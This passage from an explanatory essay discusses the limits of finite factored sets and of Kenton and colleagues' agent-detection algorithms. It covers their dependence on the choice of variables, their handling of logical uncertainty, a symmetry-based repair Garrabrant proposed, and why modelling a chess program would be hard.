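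Kenton and colleagues face a similar problem with the choice of variables. If the modeller leaves out the true utility, the algorithm labels its causes as utilities, and if she leaves out a decision, it labels the decision's effects as decisions. They accept that the labels depend on this choice, which their algorithms don't make.

Factored sets handle logical uncertainty even less well. Whether a particular program cooperates with another is a mathematical fact. If the answer is the same in every possible world, it is a constant with an empty history, so it is both before and orthogonal to every variable. To place a proof of cooperation between other variables, as *Saving Time* suggests, the model needs worlds where the mathematical facts are different. Logical induction could assign probabilities to such possibilities, but that brings back the problem with fair coins.

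On the AXRP podcast, Garrabrant described a possible repair. A model could pair a factored set with a list of allowed symmetries, such as swapping the bits of a string. The probabilities would have to respect the symmetries, so equal probabilities would no longer count as coincidences. He didn't expect the fundamental theorem to carry over unchanged, and he wasn't sure how inference would work.

MIRI promised further writing on embedded agency when it introduced the factored sets posts. The 2021 paper applies its definitions to thought experiments without listing their factors, and Kenton and colleagues work through simple diagrams instead of testing a trained system. Even a basic chess program would be harder to model, because it revises its forecast many times as it searches. Each revision would be a separate variable, and the modeller would have to specify which factors that revision adds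 to the history of the final move.
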